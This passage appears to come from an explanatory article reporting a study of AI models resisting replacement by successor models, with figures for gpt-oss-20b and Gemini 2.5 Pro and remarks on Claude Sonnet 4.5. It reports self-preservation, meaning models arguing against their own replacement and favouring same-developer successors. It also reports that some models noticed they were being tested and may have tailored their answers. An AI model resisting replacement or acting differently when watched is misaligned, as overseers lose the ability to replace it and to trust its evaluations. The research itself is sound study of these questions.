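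Longer reasoning usually made models more willing to accept replacement. The rate at which gpt-oss-20b resisted replacement was 70% at low reasoning effort, 55% at medium and 38% at high. Salib's argument might suggest the opposite, since a model that thinks for longer should see more clearly what it could lose. However, some models realized during their reasoning that they were being tested, and may have given the answer they thought the testers wanted.

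In a more realistic version, models acted as themselves and compared real benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro, from the same developer, 89% of the time. It accepted replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger results. Preferring a successor from the same developer would make sense if models from one developer tended to share goals. The researchers couldn't tell whether the preference came from the models' knowledge of product families or from deliberate training.

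These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The task also asked for advice about a company's software, so a model that argued for its own side may have been playing the role it was given, without having any lasting wish to survive.

A low rate of bias isn't always a sign of good judgement either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least biased model in the main test, accepted replacement by nearly every challenger at least half the time, including some that scored lower than it did. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that its safety training went too far. If value is fragile, such deference would be dangerous in a predecessor with good goals, because it might hand over to a successor without checking whether the successor would preserve those goals.
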